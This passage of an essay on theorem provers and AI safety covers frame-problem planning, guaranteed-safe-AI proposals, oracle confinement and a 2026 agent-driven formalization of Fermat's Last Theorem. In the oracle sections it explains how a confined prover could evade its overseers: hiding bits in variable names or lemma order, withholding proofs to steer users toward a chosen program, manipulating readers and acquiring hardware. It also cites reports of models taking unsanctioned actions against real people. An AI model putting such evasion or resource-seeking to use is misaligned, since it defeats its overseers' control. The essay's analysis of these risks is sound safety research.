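The proof fails without the axiom `staying`, even though it may seem too obvious to write down. The robot has to be in the hall to walk through the door, and no other axiom implies that it is still there after the door opens. The difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged is called the frame problem. A model with 10 actions and 100 facts could need close to 1,000 axioms like `staying`, one for each action and each fact that the action doesn't affect.

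The prover also has to use these axioms. To show that a window is still shut after 20 actions, it must prove that the window stayed shut through each one. Doing this for 100 facts could take 2,000 small proofs, most of them irrelevant to the goal. Green warned that a prover would take a long time to find solutions if it needed many such facts.

A general axiom can replace many specific ones. Green used the axiom that pushing an object leaves every other object where it was. This axiom saves work but isn't always true, because a pushed box can knock into another.

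In 1971, Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson introduced STRIPS, a planner that works out the effects of actions outside the prover. It gives each action a list of conditions that must hold beforehand, a list of facts to delete and a list of facts to add.

| Action | Must be true first | Delete | Add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Robot in hall | Door closed | Door open |
| Walk in | Robot in hall, door open | Robot in hall | Robot in room |

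After each action, STRIPS updates the description of the world from these lists and leaves everything else unchanged, so it needs no axioms about what stays the same. It uses a theorem prover only for questions about a single state, such as whether an action's conditions are met. A separate search chooses the actions by comparing the current state with the goal and looking for an action that would reduce the difference. But STRIPS is no better than Green's axiom at predicting that one box will hit another, unless someone adds the collision to the lists.

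In 1992, Henry Kautz and Bart Selman brought the whole planning problem back into logic, using a much simpler kind in which variables can only be true or false. Their method, planning as satisfiability, fixes the number of steps in advance. With two steps, the door problem needs 13 variables, nine for three facts at three moments and four for two actions at two steps. A formula combines the starting state, the goal and the rules for actions, and a program called a SAT solver looks for values that make the formula true.

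If the solver allows only one step, no values work, because the robot can't open the door and walk through it in the same step. With two steps, the solver sets "open the door at step 1" and "walk in at step 2" to true, which gives the plan. Later versions handle the frame problem with rules such as "if the door is open now and was closed a moment ago, the robot must have opened it". This takes roughly one rule per fact instead of one for every pair of fact and action. Planners based on this method won the optimal track of the international planning competition in 2004 and 2006.

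An engineer can use the same method to check safety by asking the solver for a sequence of actions that ends in a disaster. If the solver shows that no sequence of up to 50 steps does, the system is safe from that disaster for 50 steps, assuming the model is right. If it finds one, that sequence is a plan for causing the disaster, so searching for a safety flaw in a model can be the same computation as planning to cause harm in it.

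### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro helped to write, sets out a framework with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right

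For example, suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The world model describes how the water level responds to rain and to the position of the gates. The specification requires the water to stay below the top of the dam. The verifier provides a proof that the AI system keeps the water below the top in any weather the model allows. This world model has the same role as the axioms about the door.

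A controller is an example of a policy, a rule that determines what to do in each situation. A prover can contribute to such a scheme in two ways, and Green described both for computer programs. He supposed that a formula R(x, y) means "y is a sorted version of the list x". To verify a program g that somebody else has written, the prover must prove

```
for every x, R(x, g(x))
```

To write the program itself, it must prove

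```
for every x there is a y such that R(x, y)
```

in a way that shows how to compute y. QA3 did this for the simplest case, sorting two different numbers. Its proof contained a program that returns the pair unchanged if the first number is smaller and otherwise swaps them.

Verifying a given controller for the dam is like the first task. The prover may have to search hard for the proof, but somebody else has already decided when the gates will open. In the second task, the prover has to find both the controller and the proof. This would be too easy if the specification only required safety, because a controller that always leaves the gates open might be safe but useless. The users would also require something like enough water to last the summer. To meet both requirements, the prover has to work out how opening the gates in April affects the water level in August. This is planning about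 the real world, although the prover does it inside the model.

Tegmark and Omohundro divide producing a provably safe program into four steps: discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the program, and proving that the program meets the specification. AI would help people complete the specification and would do most of the rest itself. They add that creating the program and its proof together is often better than writing the program first.

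They also want an AI system to provide safety proofs for the actions it recommends if nobody understands how the system works. One system could choose the action and a separate prover could look for the proof, so the prover wouldn't have to plan. The 2024 framework also allows this, since it requires a proof about the AI system but doesn't require the prover to have designed it. However, a policy designed without a proof in mind may be very hard to prove safe. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification, and expect that most powerful systems with safety proofs won't be neural networks.

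These proposals weaken the reply about world models because they would give the prover such a model, and the most ambitious versions would have it search that model for useful policies.

### Whether anyone could state the theorem

Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversations led to a public discussion of whether a prover could solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) invited questions for Yudkowsky, Soares, Ngo and others. In the resulting thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, an anonymous reader asked about inner alignment, which is whether a trained AI pursues the objective its developers trained it on. The reader thought this might be a purely mathematical question. If so, a strong prover could answer it without knowing anything about people or the universe.

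Yudkowsky replied that if people could state a theorem whose proof would save the world, they would be "a great deal closer to survival". The reader then sketched the kind of theorem they had in mind. It would state that there is a safe optimizer f of the form

```
f : (A → R) → A
```

Here A is the set of possible actions and R is the set of results. The optimizer f takes a description of the result of each action and returns an action. A safety property might be that f never creates another optimizer that works against its objective. As with Green's programs, the proof would also provide f. The reader asked Yudkowsky what was wrong with the idea and suggested three answers: people can't state such a theorem, a proof wouldn't help much, or the search for the proof would be dangerous.

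Soares answered that the theorem is easy to prove but useless if it only requires f to choose the best action whenever it has a correct description. A function that compares every possible action and returns the best one exists, but no computer could run it on any sizable problem. A more useful theorem would require f to find a fairly good action with limited computation. Soares expected that understanding intelligence well enough to prove this would take longer than building a dangerous AI.

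Even with such a proof, Soares argued, most of the work would remain, because somebody still has to write the description that f takes as its input. He gave four reasons why this is hard:

- Physicists don't yet know the exact laws of the universe.
- Even if they did, an optimizer would need a much coarser description than one in terms of particles and fields.
- With a good coarse description, it is still hard to calculate what follows from an action.
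- It is also hard to judge how good the result is.

Anyone who could do all this would have solved alignment and would only need a program to search the description for good actions. Soares had never heard anyone name a conjecture and explain how proving it would make the world safe, though he didn't claim that no helpful theorem exists.

Yudkowsky, apparently the author of another reply, chose the reader's first explanation, that people can't state the theorem. He treated the danger of the proof search as a minor additional problem by comparison. He asked how anyone would state that an AI will put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world, when it must first invent the technology to make them. He said anyone able to state this would have done "250% of the work required to align an AGI".

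The reader answered that they had hoped for something more modest, a way to build an AI that reliably pursues whatever objective people give it. That AI might still destroy the world while making the strawberries, since its objective could leave out almost everything people care about. But the reader believed that nobody could yet build even such an AI on purpose, so a proof would be progress.

Soares's argument is a strong objection to relying on provers for safety, but it also supports the claim that proving skill could be dangerous. If writing the description is most of the work, then someone who already has a good one needs only a capable search to start making plans, and a strong prover could provide that search. The difficulty of writing the description protects people from such a prover only until someone writes it.

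The division of labor also varies greatly between problems. Green found that defining a test for a correct program is often much easier than writing the program, as with sorting. Tegmark and Omohundro similarly say it is fairly easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. In such cases, writing the specification is the smaller part of the work, and the prover does the rest. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want AI that designs biochemicals to prove that each design is safe for humans. That would require a formal model of the human body, so Soares's argument applies fully.

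AI could help write these models, as Tegmark and Omohundro intend. But an AI that writes a model of the human body has to know a lot about human bodies, so it is no longer the isolated mathematician that Ngo hoped for. The kernel can check every step from the model to the conclusion, but not whether the model accurately describes a real body.

### How accurate and how simple the model must be

Green regarded axioms about the real world as approximations at best. The institute's robot had no arms and moved boxes by bumping into them. The boxes could slip, the floor was uneven, and the weight distribution in each box was unknown. Green's solution was feedback. The robot would push a box, back up, look at where the box had ended up, and make a new plan from there. Because the robot could correct its mistakes, it could use simpler and less accurate axioms, which led to shorter proofs.

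A safety guarantee can't depend on trying again if the first mistake is the disaster. A standard result in probability shows how errors in the model add up:

```
chance of harm in reality ≤ chance of harm in the model + T × η
```

T is the number of steps, and η is the largest amount by which the model can be wrong about the probability of any event in a single step. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm in the model is at most 0.1% over T = 1,000 steps. If η is 0.01%, the guarantee for the real world is only that the chance of harm is at most 10.1%. To guarantee a limit of 0.2%, η could be no more than one in a million. The real risk may be far below these limits, but the proof wouldn't show that.

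Engineers can avoid relying on exact probabilities by modeling a range of possibilities, such as any rainfall up to twice the record. The proof then holds whatever happens within that range. But the wider the range, the fewer policies the prover can show to be safe. If the model of the dam allows extreme enough storms, the only provably safe controller may be one that keeps the reservoir almost empty.

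Adding detail to a model can make it more accurate but also harder to search. A model with 100 yes-or-no facts has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and each further fact doubles that number. The choice of axioms can matter as much as their number. Several people wrote axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, and many of their versions led to no solution. With a good set of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc puzzle easily, generating 98 intermediate statements and keeping 25.

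Green faced the same choice when the robot had to climb onto a platform to push a box off it. The prover could be given a special axiom about using a ramp, which would answer that problem quickly but help with little else, or general axioms about slopes, widths and solid surfaces, from which it could deduce that a ramp would work. The general axioms would make the search slower, but they would be more useful if the robot had to build a ramp, or to recognize one standing on its end and push it over. Green warned that a prover with very general axioms might have to rediscover a large part of mathematics or physics to solve a simple problem.

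Provers lack a world model because of how people set them up, and the search itself can work with any axioms they provide. A prover that can plan how to keep a valley dry could just as easily plan how to flood it if someone changed the specification. Its plans are only as good as the axioms, since a proof can't reveal a crack in the real dam that the model leaves out.

Engineers can already write useful formal models of dams, robots and computer logins, so the reply gives little reassurance about those systems. The reply is much stronger for plans that depend on people, because nobody has written accurate axioms for how a bank clerk reacts to a forged letter. Tegmark and Omohundro believe that people can model social systems precisely too. If they are right, it will be easier to prove that an AI can't manipulate people, but a prover with the same model could also search for ways to manipulate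 them.

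## What a prover can do outside the proof

A plan to flood a valley harms nobody until someone opens the dam's gates. According to the second half of the reply, even a prover with an accurate model of the dam can't act on such a plan if it can only write tactics. But a prover is useful only if its output reaches people, so every prover in use has some effect on them. The size of that effect depends on what its operators connect it to.

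### From one bit to the internet

The table lists a prover's possible affordances in order of reach.

| Affordance | What the prover can influence |
|---|---|
| One accept-or-reject bit | Whether people treat a theorem they chose as proved |
| A formal proof that only a checker reads | The checker, and any program that later uses the file |
| A proof that people read | What the readers believe |
| A choice of which theorems to prove | What people study and build next |
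| Tools such as a file system and code execution | The computer it runs on |
| Network access | Other computers and the people who use them |

A valid formal proof can carry a message. Suppose a proof contains 20 variable names, and the prover can pick each from ten equally good options. The kernel accepts all 10²⁰ versions, so the choice of names can carry about 66 bits, enough for an eight-letter word. The message has no effect if only the kernel reads the proof. If people read it too, the operators could have a program replace the names with standard ones, although the order of the lemmas could still carry information.

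Proofs that people read raise a problem that AI safety researchers have studied in oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even an otherwise perfectly confined oracle can affect the world through its answers, for example by manipulating, bribing or blackmailing its users. The paper models this danger by assuming that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would eventually lead to its release. This assumption is hard to believe if the only outputs are "proved" and "not proved", but much more plausible if the oracle can write a long explanation in ordinary language.

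Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, apply the idea to mathematics. They distinguish general oracles from domain-specific ones, which a larger AI system consults about a single subject. Their example is computer algebra software such as Mathematica, which solves equations and calculates integrals. They think a flaw in such a component isn't inherently risky while people use it only for its own subject, but could be dangerous inside a larger system. The system might exploit the flaw to give people answers that are hard to verify.

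Sarma and Hay list precautions such as physically isolating an oracle, allowing it only yes-or-no answers, and resetting it after each question so that it can't manipulate someone over a long series of answers. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes another precaution, running the whole AI in encrypted form. Its outputs are then encrypted too, so nobody can read them until a person with the key decides to decrypt them.

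### The provability oracle

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, published on Arbital, takes such restrictions to their limit. It is named after Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard list of axioms for mathematics. In it, Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects, and Alice adds another restriction.

| Alice's proposal | What it takes away | Bob's objection |
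|---|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | Direct action | Its goals may turn out wrong, and it will be less useful |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | Robots and other equipment | It might alter the radio signal through the currents in its own circuits |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing of its hardware | Deliberate use of the hardware | It can manipulate people |
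| Nobody tells it about people | Knowledge of whom to manipulate | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| It answers in a few bits | Persuasive text | The timing of the answer can carry information |
| People control the timing | That signal | A few bits aren't enough to do anything interesting |
| People ask which of two policies is better for avoiding an AI disaster | Nothing, but the bits now have a use | The answer might steer the future toward a hostile AI |
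| It writes ZF proofs of theorems fixed in advance, and a verifier outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it | Everything except whether a valid proof arrives | It "might actually work", but it is useless |

Unlike the other proposals, the last one doesn't require people to trust the AI. When people ask the AI to compare two policies, they can't tell a helpful answer from a harmful one. But a verifier can check a proof, and if the verifier has no bugs, an output of 1 means that the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever the AI was trying to achieve. The AI also can't change what the 1 means, because people chose the theorem beforehand.

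A prover can still withhold a proof. An output of 0 may mean that the theorem has no proof, that the AI couldn't find one, or that it found one and withheld it. This matters more when people ask many questions. A comment on the page notes that the oracle is equivalent to a good SAT solver, and that people could extract a whole solution from yes-or-no answers by asking whether one starts with 1, whether one starts with 0, and so on. It also warns that an AI that sometimes declines to answer could cause trouble.

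Suppose people want a three-bit program that meets a specification, and the only programs that do are 010, 110 and 111. They work out the program one bit at a time, first asking whether an acceptable program starts with 1, and they take silence as a no. If the prover always supplies a proof when there is one, they end up with 111. If it stays silent on the first question, they end up with 010, and if it stays silent only when they ask about 111, they end up with 110. The prover can therefore lead them to any acceptable program, including one with a defect that the specification doesn't mention.

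Resetting the prover after each question wouldn't prevent this, because identical copies can follow the same rule about when to stay silent. A better precaution is to accept a "no" only when it comes with a proof, in this case a proof that no acceptable program starts with 1. That statement is false, so the prover couldn't prove it, and staying silent would leave people with no program instead of one the prover had picked.

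### Is the safe version useless?

Alice suggests asking the final oracle whether the Riemann hypothesis, which Claude and Alpöge have since proved, is provable in ZF. Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He grants that the oracle could advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but says it would advance the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's own field by only a week or a month, because most of the work there is thinking up theorems. Alice then proposes letting the oracle suggest theorems, such as one that outlines a design for an AI. Bob answers that this gives it "a rich output channel" and a chance to slip a trick into the design of future AI systems. Arbital concludes that people who try to say exactly how they would use a restricted AI to save the world often find that it isn't very safe or isn't very useful.

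Safety proofs for existing programs are a good counterexample if "useful" has its ordinary meaning. Suppose engineers have written a controller for the dam in the previous section and want a proof that, in their model, it keeps the water below the top. They fix this theorem before the prover starts. If the verifier outputs 1, they install the controller without reading the proof, and if it outputs 0, they keep the old one. A prover that withheld the proof would keep them from installing a better controller but couldn't make them install an unsafe one. Sarma and Hay similarly suggest using mathematical oracles to prove that other parts of an AI system work correctly.

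Bob's standard is much higher than this. He compares the oracle with an AI that can act in the world and build its own nanotechnology, which might protect people from other superintelligent AIs, at least for a time. One safe dam would not provide that protection. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan to require proofs for sensitive equipment everywhere would come closer, but somebody would have to state all the theorems, and nobody yet knows how to state some of them. Bob's charge is therefore convincing for research that consists mainly of finding the right theorem, but wrong for much of software verification.

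The restrictions make verification harder. The engineers can't learn from a 0 what is wrong with their controller. A counterexample, such as a pattern of rainfall that makes the water overflow, would help them repair it, and they could check the counterexample by running the model. But the prover would gain influence by choosing which counterexample to show them. The engineers also have to write the controller themselves or get it from another source, because a prover that wrote it could choose among all the controllers that meet the specification, as in the three-bit example.

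### Minsky's machine

No such restrictions apply to the machine in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that converts the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described this machine more than a decade earlier.

The earliest traceable account is *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a message that Yudkowsky (2001) posted to a mailing list on February 27, 2001. It says that Minsky raised the scenario in a talk in fall 2000 at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. This is a listener's report, and a short wiki entry, *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. The idea could also be older than the talk. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, recalls discussing AI safety with Minsky around 1990.

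In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky described two ways the catastrophe could happen. In one, the AI wants to help people and works on the proof because someone asked, but it doesn't look far enough ahead to notice that its method would kill them. Yudkowsky thought this unlikely, because even a simple check on how much matter an action affects would prompt the AI to think harder about the consequences, and an AI able to convert the solar system should be intelligent enough to notice the problem. He also expected developers to see many smaller mistakes of this kind first.

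In the other, the developers make the proof the AI's only final goal. For people, a proof is useful because someone wants to know the answer, and nobody wants it "badly enough to kill six billion people". This AI would lack that context.

Either way, the machine needs a reason to prefer more hardware. Suppose that finishing a proof on its present hardware would take J days, and that it could get s times as much hardware in a days. If the search speeds up in proportion, getting the hardware saves time when

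```
a + J/s < J
```

If a prover first spends 30 days getting ten times as much hardware, a 1,000-day proof takes 130 days in total, but a 20-day proof takes 32, so the prover should finish the shorter one with the hardware it has. Harder theorems therefore give a planner a stronger reason to acquire resources, as Wentworth's argument about difficult problems would suggest.

A prover can make this comparison only if it has a model of its own hardware, including the fact that more hardware would speed up its search, and an action that acquires more hardware. NanoProof doesn't need such a model and has no such action. A search a million times stronger would still produce only tactics. Search strength alone therefore doesn't produce Minsky's catastrophe.

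A general model running as an agent is closer to Minsky's machine. Its training text includes the facts that AI systems run on computers and that companies rent computers out. If its operators give it network access and a way to pay, it can rent some. Whether it stays within its budget then depends on its goals and the limits its operators set.

*Creating Friendly AI* also notes that some goals, once achieved, can't be undone by any later event. An AI with only such a goal would have no reason to keep itself running afterward. Finding a proof is such a goal, since a valid proof stays valid. But the machine would seize the hardware before it found the proof, so this wouldn't protect anyone.

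### How people run strong provers in 2026

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came from a much more open setting than Alice's sealed chamber. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, the prover was a general-purpose research model, and dozens of copies worked together through software based on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped cooperating well. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, an online platform that keeps a graph of theorem statements, and they used the graph to decide what to prove next.

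Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run, which began on August 7, 2026. People wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem, and occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents wrote, checked and proved the other statements, and the finished proof uses 29,511 theorems. They had every kind of affordance in the table, though their network access may have been limited:

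- They chose which theorems to prove. One agent set aside a hard statement about modular curves and replaced it with an algebraic version.
- They wrote and compiled Lean files, and queried the platform directly to see which statements had proofs.
- They wrote to people. When a colleague asked in the team's chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized, an agent planned a short reply that would make clear that an independent check was still to come.

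So some provers have no means to act outside the proof because their developers built them that way, not because theorem proving requires it. Giving a general model such means has risks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that models in its tests took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the tests, although no real-world harm resulted.

Bob's worry about an AI that picks its own theorems applies only partly to the Fermat run. The agents chose nearly all the intermediate statements, but people had fixed the final theorem, so the choice of lemmas could not change its statement. A program called a comparator confirmed that the agents had proved exactly the theorem in a separate reference file.

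The choices could still affect people who use the rest of the proof. The agents proved only restricted versions of several famous results, including Ribet's theorem on modular forms, because the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required nothing stronger. The project's documentation warns against citing these as the general theorems, but someone who missed the warning could rely on a general result that Lean never checked. The code is also hard to read closely because it is mostly machine-written and was published without comments.

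Anthropic could probably have kept most of the prover's abilities while greatly limiting what it could do outside the proof. Lean, Mathlib and a copy of the platform could all run on an isolated network. The agents would keep their files, their tools and their choice of lemmas, and a separate machine would check the finished proof and report a single bit, whether the proof is valid. This would be close to Alice's final design, with a large team of agents inside the box. But nobody could read or reuse the proof, which mathematicians want to do. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem, welcomed Anthropic's proof partly because others can build on it.

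Isolation also becomes less reliable as the isolated system becomes more capable. *AGI Safety Literature Review* says that essentially any AI with general abilities can be turned into an oracle by constraining its interaction with the world. It adds that keeping a highly intelligent AI from breaking out may be infeasible, so the method may suit more limited systems better.

A prover may also find flaws in its checker, and then even a single accept-or-reject bit could be wrong. During the Fermat run, the platform checked each proof separately and assumed the statements that proof relied on, so the agents described the theorem in their reports as "proved on prove2me" until the independent check was complete. The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems, built them as one project and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel. A second kernel, nanoda, which other programmers wrote independently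 in a different language, also accepted the proof.
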